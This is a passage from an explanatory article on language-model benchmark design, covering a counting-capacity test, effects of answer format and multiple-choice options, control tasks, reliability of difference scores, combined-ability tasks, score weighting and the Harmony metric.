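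They tested 205 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. Some scans ended because the model reached its output limit, so they give only a minimum for its capacity. In every scan that ended because of wrong answers, the model lost count well before the limit of 3,000 items. The median capacity was 50, and the highest was 627, by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Accuracy usually collapsed over a narrow range of lengths.

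The median rose by a factor of only 1.6, from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for the models from 2026, while the amount of text that models can accept grew by a factor of about 80. Some newer models count less far than older ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 133. Small differences between models mean little because two runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%.

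### Why reasoning seldom helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. For half of the models, the change was between a loss of three items and a gain of seven. DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the large exceptions. Its capacity was 12 without reasoning and at least 80 with it, once Dai and Fan raised the output limit.

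Dai and Fan argue that reasoning helps when a model can tie its notes to particular places in the text. Claude Sonnet 5, which counts only to 89, can follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word points to another. It can write down the word it has reached and find the next link. In a row of identical letters, a note of "40 so far" does not show which letter was the fortieth. When models tried to count by writing the sequence out, they often counted their own copy, which no longer matched the original. In 434 of the 697 wrong answers they examined, Dai and Fan found that the number did not follow from the visible reasoning.

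Other experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Asking for the number in words did not consistently raise or lower the capacity. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash also made mistakes when they only had to copy the sequence, at 448 and 420 items, so arithmetic can't explain all the errors. But Sonnet 5 could copy five times as many items as it could count, so the two tasks evidently have different limits.

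### Even counting is not pure

If the test measured only the ability to count, the choice of symbol would make no difference. In fact, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 when commas separated the letters and 19 when the section sign (§) did. Dai and Fan tried 16 models with 11 encodings, meaning combinations of a symbol and a separator. These are some of the results:

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs |
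|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Across all 176 combinations, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in log capacity, and differences between encodings accounted for only 6%. The 6% covers only effects that are similar for every model. Effects that differ between models fall into the rest of the variance, along with random variation between runs. For example, the section sign cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity to about a ninth but left Gemini's almost unchanged.

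The 77% also depends on which models are compared. The typical capacities of these 16 models ranged from 12 to 295. When Dai and Fan repeated the analysis with six open models whose capacities were within a factor of three of one another, the model accounted for 39% and the encoding for 30%. The test therefore separates widely different models well, but the encoding can decide the order of two that are closer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts almost three times as far as Claude Haiku 4.5 with commas, but Haiku counts three times as far as Sonnet with section signs.

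The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within each of the 16 models, so correcting for token counts would not remove the problem. Testing every model with several encodings and reporting the median and range would be safer.

### From counting to long tasks

Dai and Fan measured a limit on counting. They hypothesise that counting is the simplest case of an ability they call *task modelling*, which means keeping a running summary that every step contributes to but no single part of the text records. An AI agent may need this ability when it works for hours and its next step depends on everything that has happened so far.

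Their main evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and time horizon, a measure calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Across 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.83, and it was still 0.74 after controlling for general capability using Epoch AI's index of results on many benchmarks. Two other benchmarks initially had similar correlations with counting capacity, but these fell to 0.07 and 0.30 after the same adjustment. General capability therefore does not fully explain the link between counting capacity and time horizon.

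The link between counting capacity and a model's horizon is still uncertain. Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks. It remains significant after a correction for that screening, but the adjusted correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.87. Adding counting capacity to the general index may not improve predictions of a model's horizon. Individual models can also be far from the pattern. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same counting capacity, but their horizons are 100 and 719 minutes. GPT-5.2 counts about a quarter as far as Opus 4 but has a horizon more than three times as long.

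A test closer to real work gives mixed results. Dai and Fan asked models to follow objects through a series of swaps between locations. With reasoning off, models that counted further also tended to track more swaps. The correlation was 0.66 across 22 models, but only 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. Turning reasoning on typically multiplied tracking capacity by 4.6 but hardly changed counting capacity. Real agents reason and keep notes, so it is unclear why a limit that notes can often get around should restrict them.

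Some narrow experimental evidence supports a shared mechanism. When Dai and Fan replaced part of one open model's internal activity with activity from a different sequence, the model continued from that sequence's count. In the swapping task, the same edit moved the reported locations towards those in the other story in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% for a dummy edit. They also had two models do a second task while counting. Following a chain of words cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, but most of the other demanding tasks did not reduce capacity more than easy ones did.

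Data from more models would help test the hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors would be particularly useful because they cannot count nearly as far as Opus 4.6, and METR had not published their horizons when Dai and Fan made their comparison. If the hypothesis is right, these models' horizons should be shorter than their general capability would predict. Dai and Fan also suggest that an agent may have to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass, in which case its counting capacity would limit how many notes it can use. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same job with longer and longer logs. Agents that count poorly should fail first, even among models of equal general capability.

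An experiment that changed counting ability directly would be even more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of a model to count further and another, for the same amount of time, on something unrelated, then give both copies long tasks that neither had practised. If only the first copy improved, that would be good evidence that the two abilities are connected. If the first copy learned to count to 5,000 but got no better at long tasks, developers could raise a model's counting score without improving the ability the test was meant to reveal, as happened with earlier systems that passed bAbI.

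## Controlling for demands that cannot be removed

The counting test needs no knowledge and offers no answer options, yet changing the symbol could reverse the order of two models. Some demand of this kind always remains, because a model has to read each question and answer it in some format. Designers can still measure how much a demand they can't remove affects the scores.

### What right and wrong answers show

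A wrong answer can come from a failure at anything the question requires. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, asked experts to find the causes of 120 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave on their benchmark. The experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Most of the other errors involved more basic demands, such as understanding the question (4%) or choosing an option (5%).

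The experts reviewed only wrong answers, but right answers can mislead too. A model may have guessed, remembered the question or ruled out the other options. The four-parameter version of item response theory, which Land and Bikel use to find faulty answer keys, can describe both problems:

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A very weak model succeeds with probability *c*, the floor, and a very strong one succeeds with probability *d*, the ceiling. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either has the ability and succeeds with probability *d*, or lacks it and succeeds with probability *c*. A right answer is then evidence for the ability with a likelihood ratio of *d* to *c*, and a wrong answer is evidence against it with a ratio of 1 − *c* to 1 − *d*. The table compares two invented questions.

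| Question | Floor | Ceiling | Strength of a right answer as evidence for the ability | Strength of a wrong answer as evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, few other demands | 0.25 | 0.95 | 3.8 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Free answer, long text, strict format | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Shortcuts raise the floor, which makes right answers less informative. Unwanted demands lower the ceiling, which makes wrong answers less informative.

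### Demands that hide what small models can do

Developmental psychologists faced the second problem long before AI researchers did. A young child may fail a task just because the question is confusing, and infants who cannot yet talk will look towards an object when someone names it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each of four abilities in two ways.

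| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits that complete a pattern | Choose from a set of answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one |
| Word prediction | Answer a prompt asking which word comes next | Continue the passage itself |
| Grammar | Answer a prompt asking which of two sentences is more correct | Give the correct sentence a higher probability |

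The last two rows test the effect of instruction following. None of the models was trained to follow instructions, so a model might predict the next word well from the passage alone but do badly when given an instruction to predict it.

Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was greater for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning. Hu and Frank also tracked two of the abilities during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, and both showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. Someone who used only the harder tests could conclude that an ability appears at a certain model size, when the larger models had only become able to handle the test's demands.

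Current chat models follow simple instructions easily, but weak models can still fail on stricter ones. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) required models to solve 436 textbook problems by writing a program for each one. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate science, scored between 0.8% and 3.1%. Both did better when they could answer in prose, so the programming requirement caused some of their failures, although Ran and colleagues attribute most of them to weak underlying models.

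### Multiple choice

Hu and Frank used answer options to detect abilities that a model might not show in a free answer. But a model can also get credit for an ability it lacks when it is given options, so a higher score with options doesn't show which format measures the ability better.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five ways. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. Guessing accounts for part of this. A model that can answer 60% of four-option questions without help should score 70% if it guesses the rest. Raman and colleagues call anything above that level *exploitation*:

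exploitation = score with options − (free score + (1 − free score) / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of options. If the model in this example scored 92% with options, its exploitation would be 22 points.

Nearly every model still did better with options after this correction. When models reasoned first and only then saw the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their free-text performance. Delaying the options is less effective for models trained to reason, because they can reason again once the options appear.

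Ran and colleagues found a similar gap on 670 numerical problems and checked three other explanations. They accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value to allow for near misses, and corrected each multiple-choice score *p* for lucky guesses using (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75. They also looked for faulty answer keys. The table shows results for the three models they tested in both formats, before they removed the problems with faulty keys.

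| Model | Choosing an option, corrected for guessing | Computing the answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash scores about 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 when the models choose from options, but 7 points lower when they compute the answer. Removing faulty problems reduced the gap between each model's scores in the two formats to between 12 and 27 points across six models. Models often computed a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Having to write a program probably explains little of the gap for the stronger models, which did about equally well in code and in prose on the main set of 436 problems.

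Giving models answer options doesn't always help them. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases, both in free text and with options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts differed between the formats. Ten were passes only in free text and six were passes only with options. The totals differ by only four, with 12 passes in free text and 8 with options, so most of these changes can't be seen from the totals alone. However, six of the ten passes found only in free text came from a single case about the spine, and some verdicts might have changed between two runs in the same format. A designer should repeat each version to see how often that happens.

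*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the answer options from HiToM, a test of working out what people believe. Reasoning models' scores improved, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Even the lettering of the options can matter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested models on deciding how urgently patients needed care. A small Gemma model scored 55.0% when it chose from lettered options and 71.7% when it answered in free text. Shuffling which letter went with which answer raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8%, but made little difference to the two other models.

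No standard correction would cover all these cases. Raman and colleagues found especially large gaps in large models, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that answer options raised scores on its news questions by about 11 points for the strongest models and 21 for the weakest. Designers have to measure the effect on their own benchmark and the models they test.

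### Output format, length and wording

Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the effect of format requirements, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows why. All 12 of its fine-tuned versions seemed worse than the original model at commonsense questions, with a headline deficit of 3.0 points (nine answers out of 300). When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to reply with only a letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points (five answers), and they withdrew the claim. The new prompt also stopped the models from reasoning at length, so it changed more than the answer format. It was unusable for logic questions, where the original model fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

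*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested how input length affects five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when that information came immediately before the question. A model that can quote the right passage may therefore still perform worse because the document is long.

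Prompt wording is easier to vary. Wang and colleagues tested 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. On MMLU-Pro, scores usually varied by about 2 points and at most by 3.7. Ran and colleagues reworded each of their problems five times and found no significant effect on any model's accuracy. A designer can test a few wordings and report the range of scores, which shows whether a two-point lead could depend on the choice of prompt.

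### Control tasks and matched pairs

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest control task keeps the options and deletes the question. Any score above chance must then come from clues in the options or from the model having seen them before.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's additional options make lucky guesses rarer, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of them, which may have made the right answer easier to spot. The experiment shows only that the options contain clues, and a model given the question may not use them. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

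The opposite control keeps the question but changes the options so that the right answer should be obvious. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. If a model still fails, it may be struggling with the format, or the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. In another version, they replace the right answer with "No Answer" to see whether models choose it over a plausible wrong option.

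A matched pair is two versions of a question that differ in one demand. A designer can test the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to one version, or the effect of answer options by asking the question with and without them. Chandak and colleagues score the answers given without options by having another language model compare each one with the reference answer. On competition mathematics, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check, even when the model doing the comparison had only 1.7 billion parameters.

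Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these is true?", can't be answered without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a specific, unique answer, which removed more than half of the set and raised the share of science and mathematics. A fair comparison between formats must use the same remaining questions in both, or a difference in subject mix could look like an effect of format.

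If the unwanted demand is knowledge, one version of the question can supply the missing fact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, extracted short facts from one model's written reasoning on science questions and gave them to another model along with the questions. With these facts, ordinary models could outperform versions of themselves that had been trained to reason, by 10% or more. This suggests that difficulty retrieving the right knowledge had been holding the ordinary models back.

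But an ordinary model also improved when given facts taken from a reasoning model derived from it, even when it already knew those facts, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked a fact. The list also shows the model which facts matter, and working that out is arguably part of reasoning. A designer could mix the needed facts with true but irrelevant ones. A model that only lacked knowledge should still improve, while one that needed help choosing the facts should improve less.

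### Switching step-by-step reasoning on and off

Wang and colleagues compared models that answered directly with the same models writing out their reasoning first. These are their results on MMLU and on their own test:

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, step by step | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
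| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Written reasoning added 19.1 points to GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, and it lowered the MMLU scores of three of the five models. These models' average MMLU scores evidently depended little on written reasoning, as one would expect if most of the questions test recall.

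The average gain from chain-of-thought prompting hides a minority of questions that do benefit. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Models can do some reasoning without writing it down, so a question that shows no gain may still require reasoning.

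The large gains on MMLU-Pro are harder to interpret because its questions are also more difficult and have more options. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to compare those options, so some of the 19.1-point gain could come from exploiting them. Running MMLU-Pro with and without options, and with reasoning on and off in each case, would help settle this. If reasoning added just as much without the options, exploiting them couldn't explain the gain.

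Some of the gain may also come from better arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written reasoning mainly helped with carrying it out. Passing the plan to a program usually worked even better.

Reasoning can even improve simple recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that mostly need a single fact. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right with reasoning off. Accuracy rose to 26.2% when the researchers turned reasoning on but replaced the model's reasoning text with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Using the sentence only once helped less, so reasoning mode alone didn't explain the whole gain. The model's real reasoning helped more than the filler, partly because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer.

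*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models did 6.9% worse on knowledge questions, on average, when they had to leave their reasoning empty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) points out that a model may also derive a fact it cannot recall from others that it can. The same question can then test recall in one model and reasoning in another. Switching reasoning on and off shows whether written steps raise a score, but showing why requires other controls.

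### Why subtracting a control score is risky

If a designer subtracts the control score from the main score to measure the ability, the difference can be much noisier than either score.

The *reliability* of a score is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences and not noise. If two scores have equal variances and their noise is independent, a standard formula in psychometrics gives

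reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.95, and they correlate at 0.90. The difference between them has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.20, and noise contributes 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.10 of that, so the reliability of the difference is only 0.5. Subtraction cancels most of the real variation because the two scores share it, but the noise in both remains.

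Making both tests five times as long would raise the reliability of the difference to about 0.83. Using the same questions in both versions also helps, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores and some of the noise cancels in the difference. Low reliability mainly affects comparisons between individual models, so the average gap across many models can still be precise. Raman and colleagues' ranking of models by exploitation needs particular caution, because exploitation is a difference between two scores.

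Subtraction also assumes that an unwanted demand lowers every model's score by the same number of points. That assumption is wrong if a model must meet two demands to succeed, because the probabilities then multiply. In the next example, models C and D apply rules equally well, but D has more trouble with the answer format. The control task requires only the format, and neither test allows lucky guesses.

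| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Copes with the format (control score) | 90% | 60% |
| Main score | 72% | 48% |
| Control score minus main score | 18 points | 12 points |
| Main score divided by control score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Subtraction makes D look better at applying rules, while division correctly shows that the two models are equal. Hu and Frank measured their gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. This scale handles scores near 0% and 100% better, but the gaps would still differ, at 1.25 for C and 0.49 for D.

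Division works only if failures at the two demands are independent and the designer has first corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing. It is also unreliable when the control score is low. If noise reduced D's control score from 60% to 50%, D's estimated ability would rise from 0.80 to 0.96.

Simplifying the format until every model scores at least 95% on the control task is safer, because the main score then needs almost no correction. If some models still fall short, the designer can report both scores and avoid treating those models' failures as evidence about the ability. The designer can also count only the questions whose control version the model answered correctly. Models should then be compared on the questions where all of them passed the control, because otherwise their scores could come from different sets of questions.

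### A control design for the piano question

The repaired piano question includes its rules so that a model doesn't need to know contract law. Suppose the designer writes 300 sets of facts, each with two versions that differ in one rule. The first version gives the real rule that a posted acceptance takes effect on posting, and the second gives an invented rule that it takes effect two days later. For Ana and Ben's letters, the answer is yes under the real rule and no under the invented one.

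The model replies "yes" or "no" and earns a point only if it gets both versions right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 25%. A model can't earn the point by using clues in the names, dates or text length, because these are identical in both versions.

In half of the sets, the invented rule delays the withdrawal instead, and the designer chooses dates for which the answer is "no" under real contract law but "yes" under the invented rule. This separates models that fall back on real contract law from models that just tend to say yes.

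Each set also has two companion tests, which the designer scores in pairs like the main test:

- **Reading control.** The model sees the same rules and letters but only has to say whether the withdrawal reached Ben before the acceptance reached Ana. The second version changes one date so that the answer changes.
- **Supplied dates.** The text states the day on which each letter takes effect, and the model has to say whether there is a contract. It no longer has to work out those days from the rules.

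The designer also writes two more wordings of every question, and a version in which the model names the day the contract begins or replies "none". The intended reading is that models with higher main scores are better at applying supplied rules. Before testing any model, the designer records which results would count against it:

| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reading-control score is almost as low as the main score | The model has trouble finding and comparing dates |
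| Most errors match the answer under real contract law | The model relies on what it remembers |
| Models change order when they have to name the day | The answer format affects the ranking |
| Scores vary more between wordings than between models | The ranking depends on the prompt |
| Supplying the dates hardly improves a low score | The model fails at the final comparison, before rule application becomes the obstacle |

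With 300 pairs, a main score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a model with that score got 98% on the reading control and 97% with the dates supplied, its failures would mostly come from working out when each letter takes effect, which is what the designer meant to test. If another model scored 60% but got only 64% on the reading control, the designer could conclude very little about its ability to apply rules.

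## What narrow tasks miss, and how to report scores

A model that passes every control on the piano question can apply supplied rules to a few short facts. A lawyer with a real dispute would also need it to find the right rules, pick the relevant letters out of a long file and write clear advice. Most paid work combines abilities like this, and a model could be good at each one separately but bad at using them together. If so, its narrow scores would overstate how useful it is.

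### Tasks that need two abilities

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 models in *Law of the Weakest Link*. They chose seven abilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools such as a web browser, and handling long texts. They also chose seven pairs of these abilities that often occur together in real requests, such as coding with long texts. A prompt for tool use with reasoning might ask whether Tokyo's rainfall has gone up or down over the past decade. Each ability and each pair has 100 prompts, 1,400 in all, and 60% of them are hard.

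The prompts are open-ended, so most have no single right answer. Experts therefore rated three sample answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings, and GPT-4o used these examples to grade each new answer. In a trial, its grades correlated at 0.70 with the experts' ratings. Two experts gave an answer the same rating only 55% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

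In 58 cases, a model's scores for the two abilities in a pair differed by more than three points (on a scale up to 100). Its score on prompts that needed both abilities was lower than either score in 38 of these cases, and fell between the two but closer to the lower one in the other 20. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, scored 74.7 on long texts and 69.7 on coding, but 58.2 on prompts that needed both.

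A model can score lower on questions that need two abilities than on tests of either ability alone, even if it has no trouble combining them. Model A from the earlier example answers only 54% of the questions that need both recall and reasoning, assuming no guessing, because it can fail at either one. To detect difficulty with combining abilities, a designer should compare the combined score with the product of the separate scores. If model A scored only 40%, the missing 14 points would need another explanation.

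The combined prompts might simply be harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, but only the Spanish pairs can be checked directly, because their prompts are translations. In the published scores, the 17 models lost an average of 1.6 points when the reasoning prompts changed from English to Spanish, though five gained slightly. On coding with long texts, for which annotators wrote new prompts, models scored an average of 8.9 points below the weaker of their two abilities. Some of that loss may come from harder prompts, although a second language may also be unusually easy to add.

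The results also depend on the grader. Combined scores clustered slightly below the weaker ability's score when GPT-4o was the grader, and slightly above it when Claude was. The finding that combined scores stay close to the weaker ability's score is therefore better supported than the finding that they usually fall below it.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to change one ability at a time by giving two models special instructions. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at image recognition than at reasoning. Instructions aimed at image recognition raised its image score by 3.7 points and its combined score by 4.6, although its reasoning score fell by 1.4. Instructions aimed at reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points, but its image score fell by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5. These changes are small for sets of 100 prompts, and GPT-4o refined the instructions using results from the same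 benchmark. If the pattern is real, it also supports keeping narrow tests, because a developer who saw only the combined score couldn't tell which ability to work on.

Later evidence, from Zhu's analysis, is less direct. Its four benchmarks of paid work and tool use presumably combine several abilities. When Zhu predicted scores on each of the four from the other benchmarks, an average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. Scores on other tests may therefore predict combined performance fairly well. But the predictors for each of the four included the other three, so scores on one combined task may have been predicting scores on another.

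In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for breadth. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each model and used it to predict METR's time horizons. The estimate explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Six of those benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, predicted worse than assuming every model had the average time horizon.

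### Coverage, targeting and upkeep

Narrow tests leave many combinations of abilities untested. Seven abilities form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and Zhong and colleagues tested only seven pairs. A broad benchmark doesn't test these combinations just by covering many subjects. MMLU has questions on law and others on computer science, but none requires a model to read a case file and write a program to sort it. Averaging scores on separate questions can't show whether a model can combine the abilities they test. A designer can cover the most important combinations with a few tasks that resemble the intended work, and use narrow tests to explain failures on those tasks.

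Developers can also train for a narrow test more easily than for a broad one. A program that generates endless test questions can also generate endless training questions, so a 20-point gain on the test may mean very little. In an equally weighted average of 38 tests, the same gain would add only about half a point. Broad indices are still partly exposed to this problem. Epoch AI, which publishes a composite index using the method of Ho and colleagues, warns that the index may overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. To limit this kind of training, the designer of a narrow test can keep some question formats private.

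Maintaining many tests also takes more work than maintaining one. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer left much room for models' scores to improve, and that this was more likely for older benchmarks. Generated tests with adjustable difficulty are easier to renew.

The hardest problem to avoid with narrow tasks is their weak link to practical use. Ehud Reiter, who works on AI for patients, argues in the blog post *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that researchers prefer abilities that are easy to measure. Few people use language models to solve competition mathematics, but patients need explanations that won't upset them, and Reiter struggled to get support for a benchmark that tests whether models can provide them. A designer who insists on automatic scoring and a single ability may make this bias worse.

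This objection also applies to many broad benchmarks. Reiter wants test suites to cover more of the abilities that users care about, and criticises one suite for including both MMLU-Pro and GPQA but nothing on software development. A researcher who had helped to rate the demands of benchmark questions accepted, in a comment under the post, that those questions were artificial. Someone would still have to check whether the ratings help to predict success on real tasks.

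### Hidden weights

Anyone who reports several abilities as one number must give each a weight. MMLU counts every question equally, which gives its STEM questions a weight of 22%. A model that improves by ten points on those questions gains 2.2 points on the average, while the same improvement on the other questions adds 7.8 points.

The table shows how models A and B would score with other weights, again assuming that STEM questions need only reasoning and the others need only recall.

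| Weighting | Weight of STEM | Ten more points in STEM add | Ten more points elsewhere add | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | 22% | 2.2 | 7.8 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| Every subject counts equally | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Each half counts equally | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Weights for a science laboratory | 80% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 74.5% | 88.0% |

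The order of the models reverses from one row to the next, although neither model changes. No row is neutral, so the designer should state the weights and publish the separate results so that readers can apply their own weights. Weighting subjects equally, which may look fairer, would make each of the 100 abstract algebra questions count as much as 15 professional law questions, and a few lucky guesses in algebra would matter more.

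Paquin and Jain found that MMLU's overall ranking of models follows the non-STEM ranking more closely than the STEM ranking, and that about half of the difference comes from the number of questions in each group.

### When a subscore is worth reporting

Separate scores can be too noisy to be useful. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of five percentage points. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate models on the leaderboard whose overall scores agreed to within 0.1%. The two copies in a pair were typically three places apart in the STEM ranking, and one pair was 23 places apart. The difference between two subscores is even noisier. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, according to figures Zhu quotes from their review.

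Subscores can also be too alike. After a correction for noise, scores on the two halves of MMLU correlate at 0.977. The non-STEM part of MMLU contains very little noise, so it captures about 0.977², or 95%, of the variation in models' STEM ability. A short STEM test captures a share equal to its reliability, so it is the better measure of STEM ability only if its reliability is above about 0.95.

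If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 100-question test with a standard error of five points has a reliability of 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.90. The law and history questions would then predict STEM ability better than the STEM test itself. With all 3,153 STEM questions, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and reliability rises above 0.99, so the STEM subscore is worth reporting. The designer should repeat this calculation for the models that readers are likely to compare. Noise matters more among models of similar strength, but their abilities may also be less closely related.

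A profile of abilities is more informative than subject scores. The 18 demand ratings are a better basis for a profile than the separate indices of retrieval and reasoning demands that Paquin and Jain recommend publishing. A program would calculate those indices from the text of the questions before any model takes the test, but the text features it would use predict too little of a question's difficulty for the indices to be much use yet.

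### Harmony

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose adding one number to the average. Their measure, Harmony, runs from 0 to 1 and should be high when a model's performance is spread evenly across the parts of a benchmark. To find the parts, they group questions for which the model predicts similar answers with similar probabilities. Each of the *k* parts then receives a share

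*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*) / *b*)²) / (the same expression summed over all parts)

Here *w*ᵢ is the part's share of the questions, *a*ᵢ is the model's accuracy on it, and *μ* is the overall average. The width *b* is at least two percentage points and grows with the typical spread of the part scores. A part far from the average gets a small share. Harmony is the entropy of the shares, which measures how equal they are:

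Harmony = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted, often significantly, on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. A model's average score on PubMedQA may therefore depend heavily on which kinds of question are common in it.

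The procedure explains part of this contrast. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony, about 7% at a Harmony of 0.9 and 24% at 0.5. Removing more questions naturally changes scores more, though the researchers also examined how sensitive their results were to the pruning rate.

Some invented results for a four-part benchmark show a more basic limitation of the formula. The average is 70% in every row.

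| Sizes of the parts | Scores on the parts | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 80, 80, 80, 40 | 0.79 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0.68 |
| Equal | 68, 69, 71, 72 | 0.97 |
| Equal | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 0.97 |
| Equal | 90, 90, 50, 50 | 1.00 |

Harmony detects the single weak part in the second row. But it is lower in the third row because one part has most of the questions, even though the average describes every part perfectly. Harmony also can't distinguish a range of 68 to 72 from a range of 50 to 90, because *b* grows with the spread. In the last row it is perfect although no part scores near 70%, because all four are equally far from the average.

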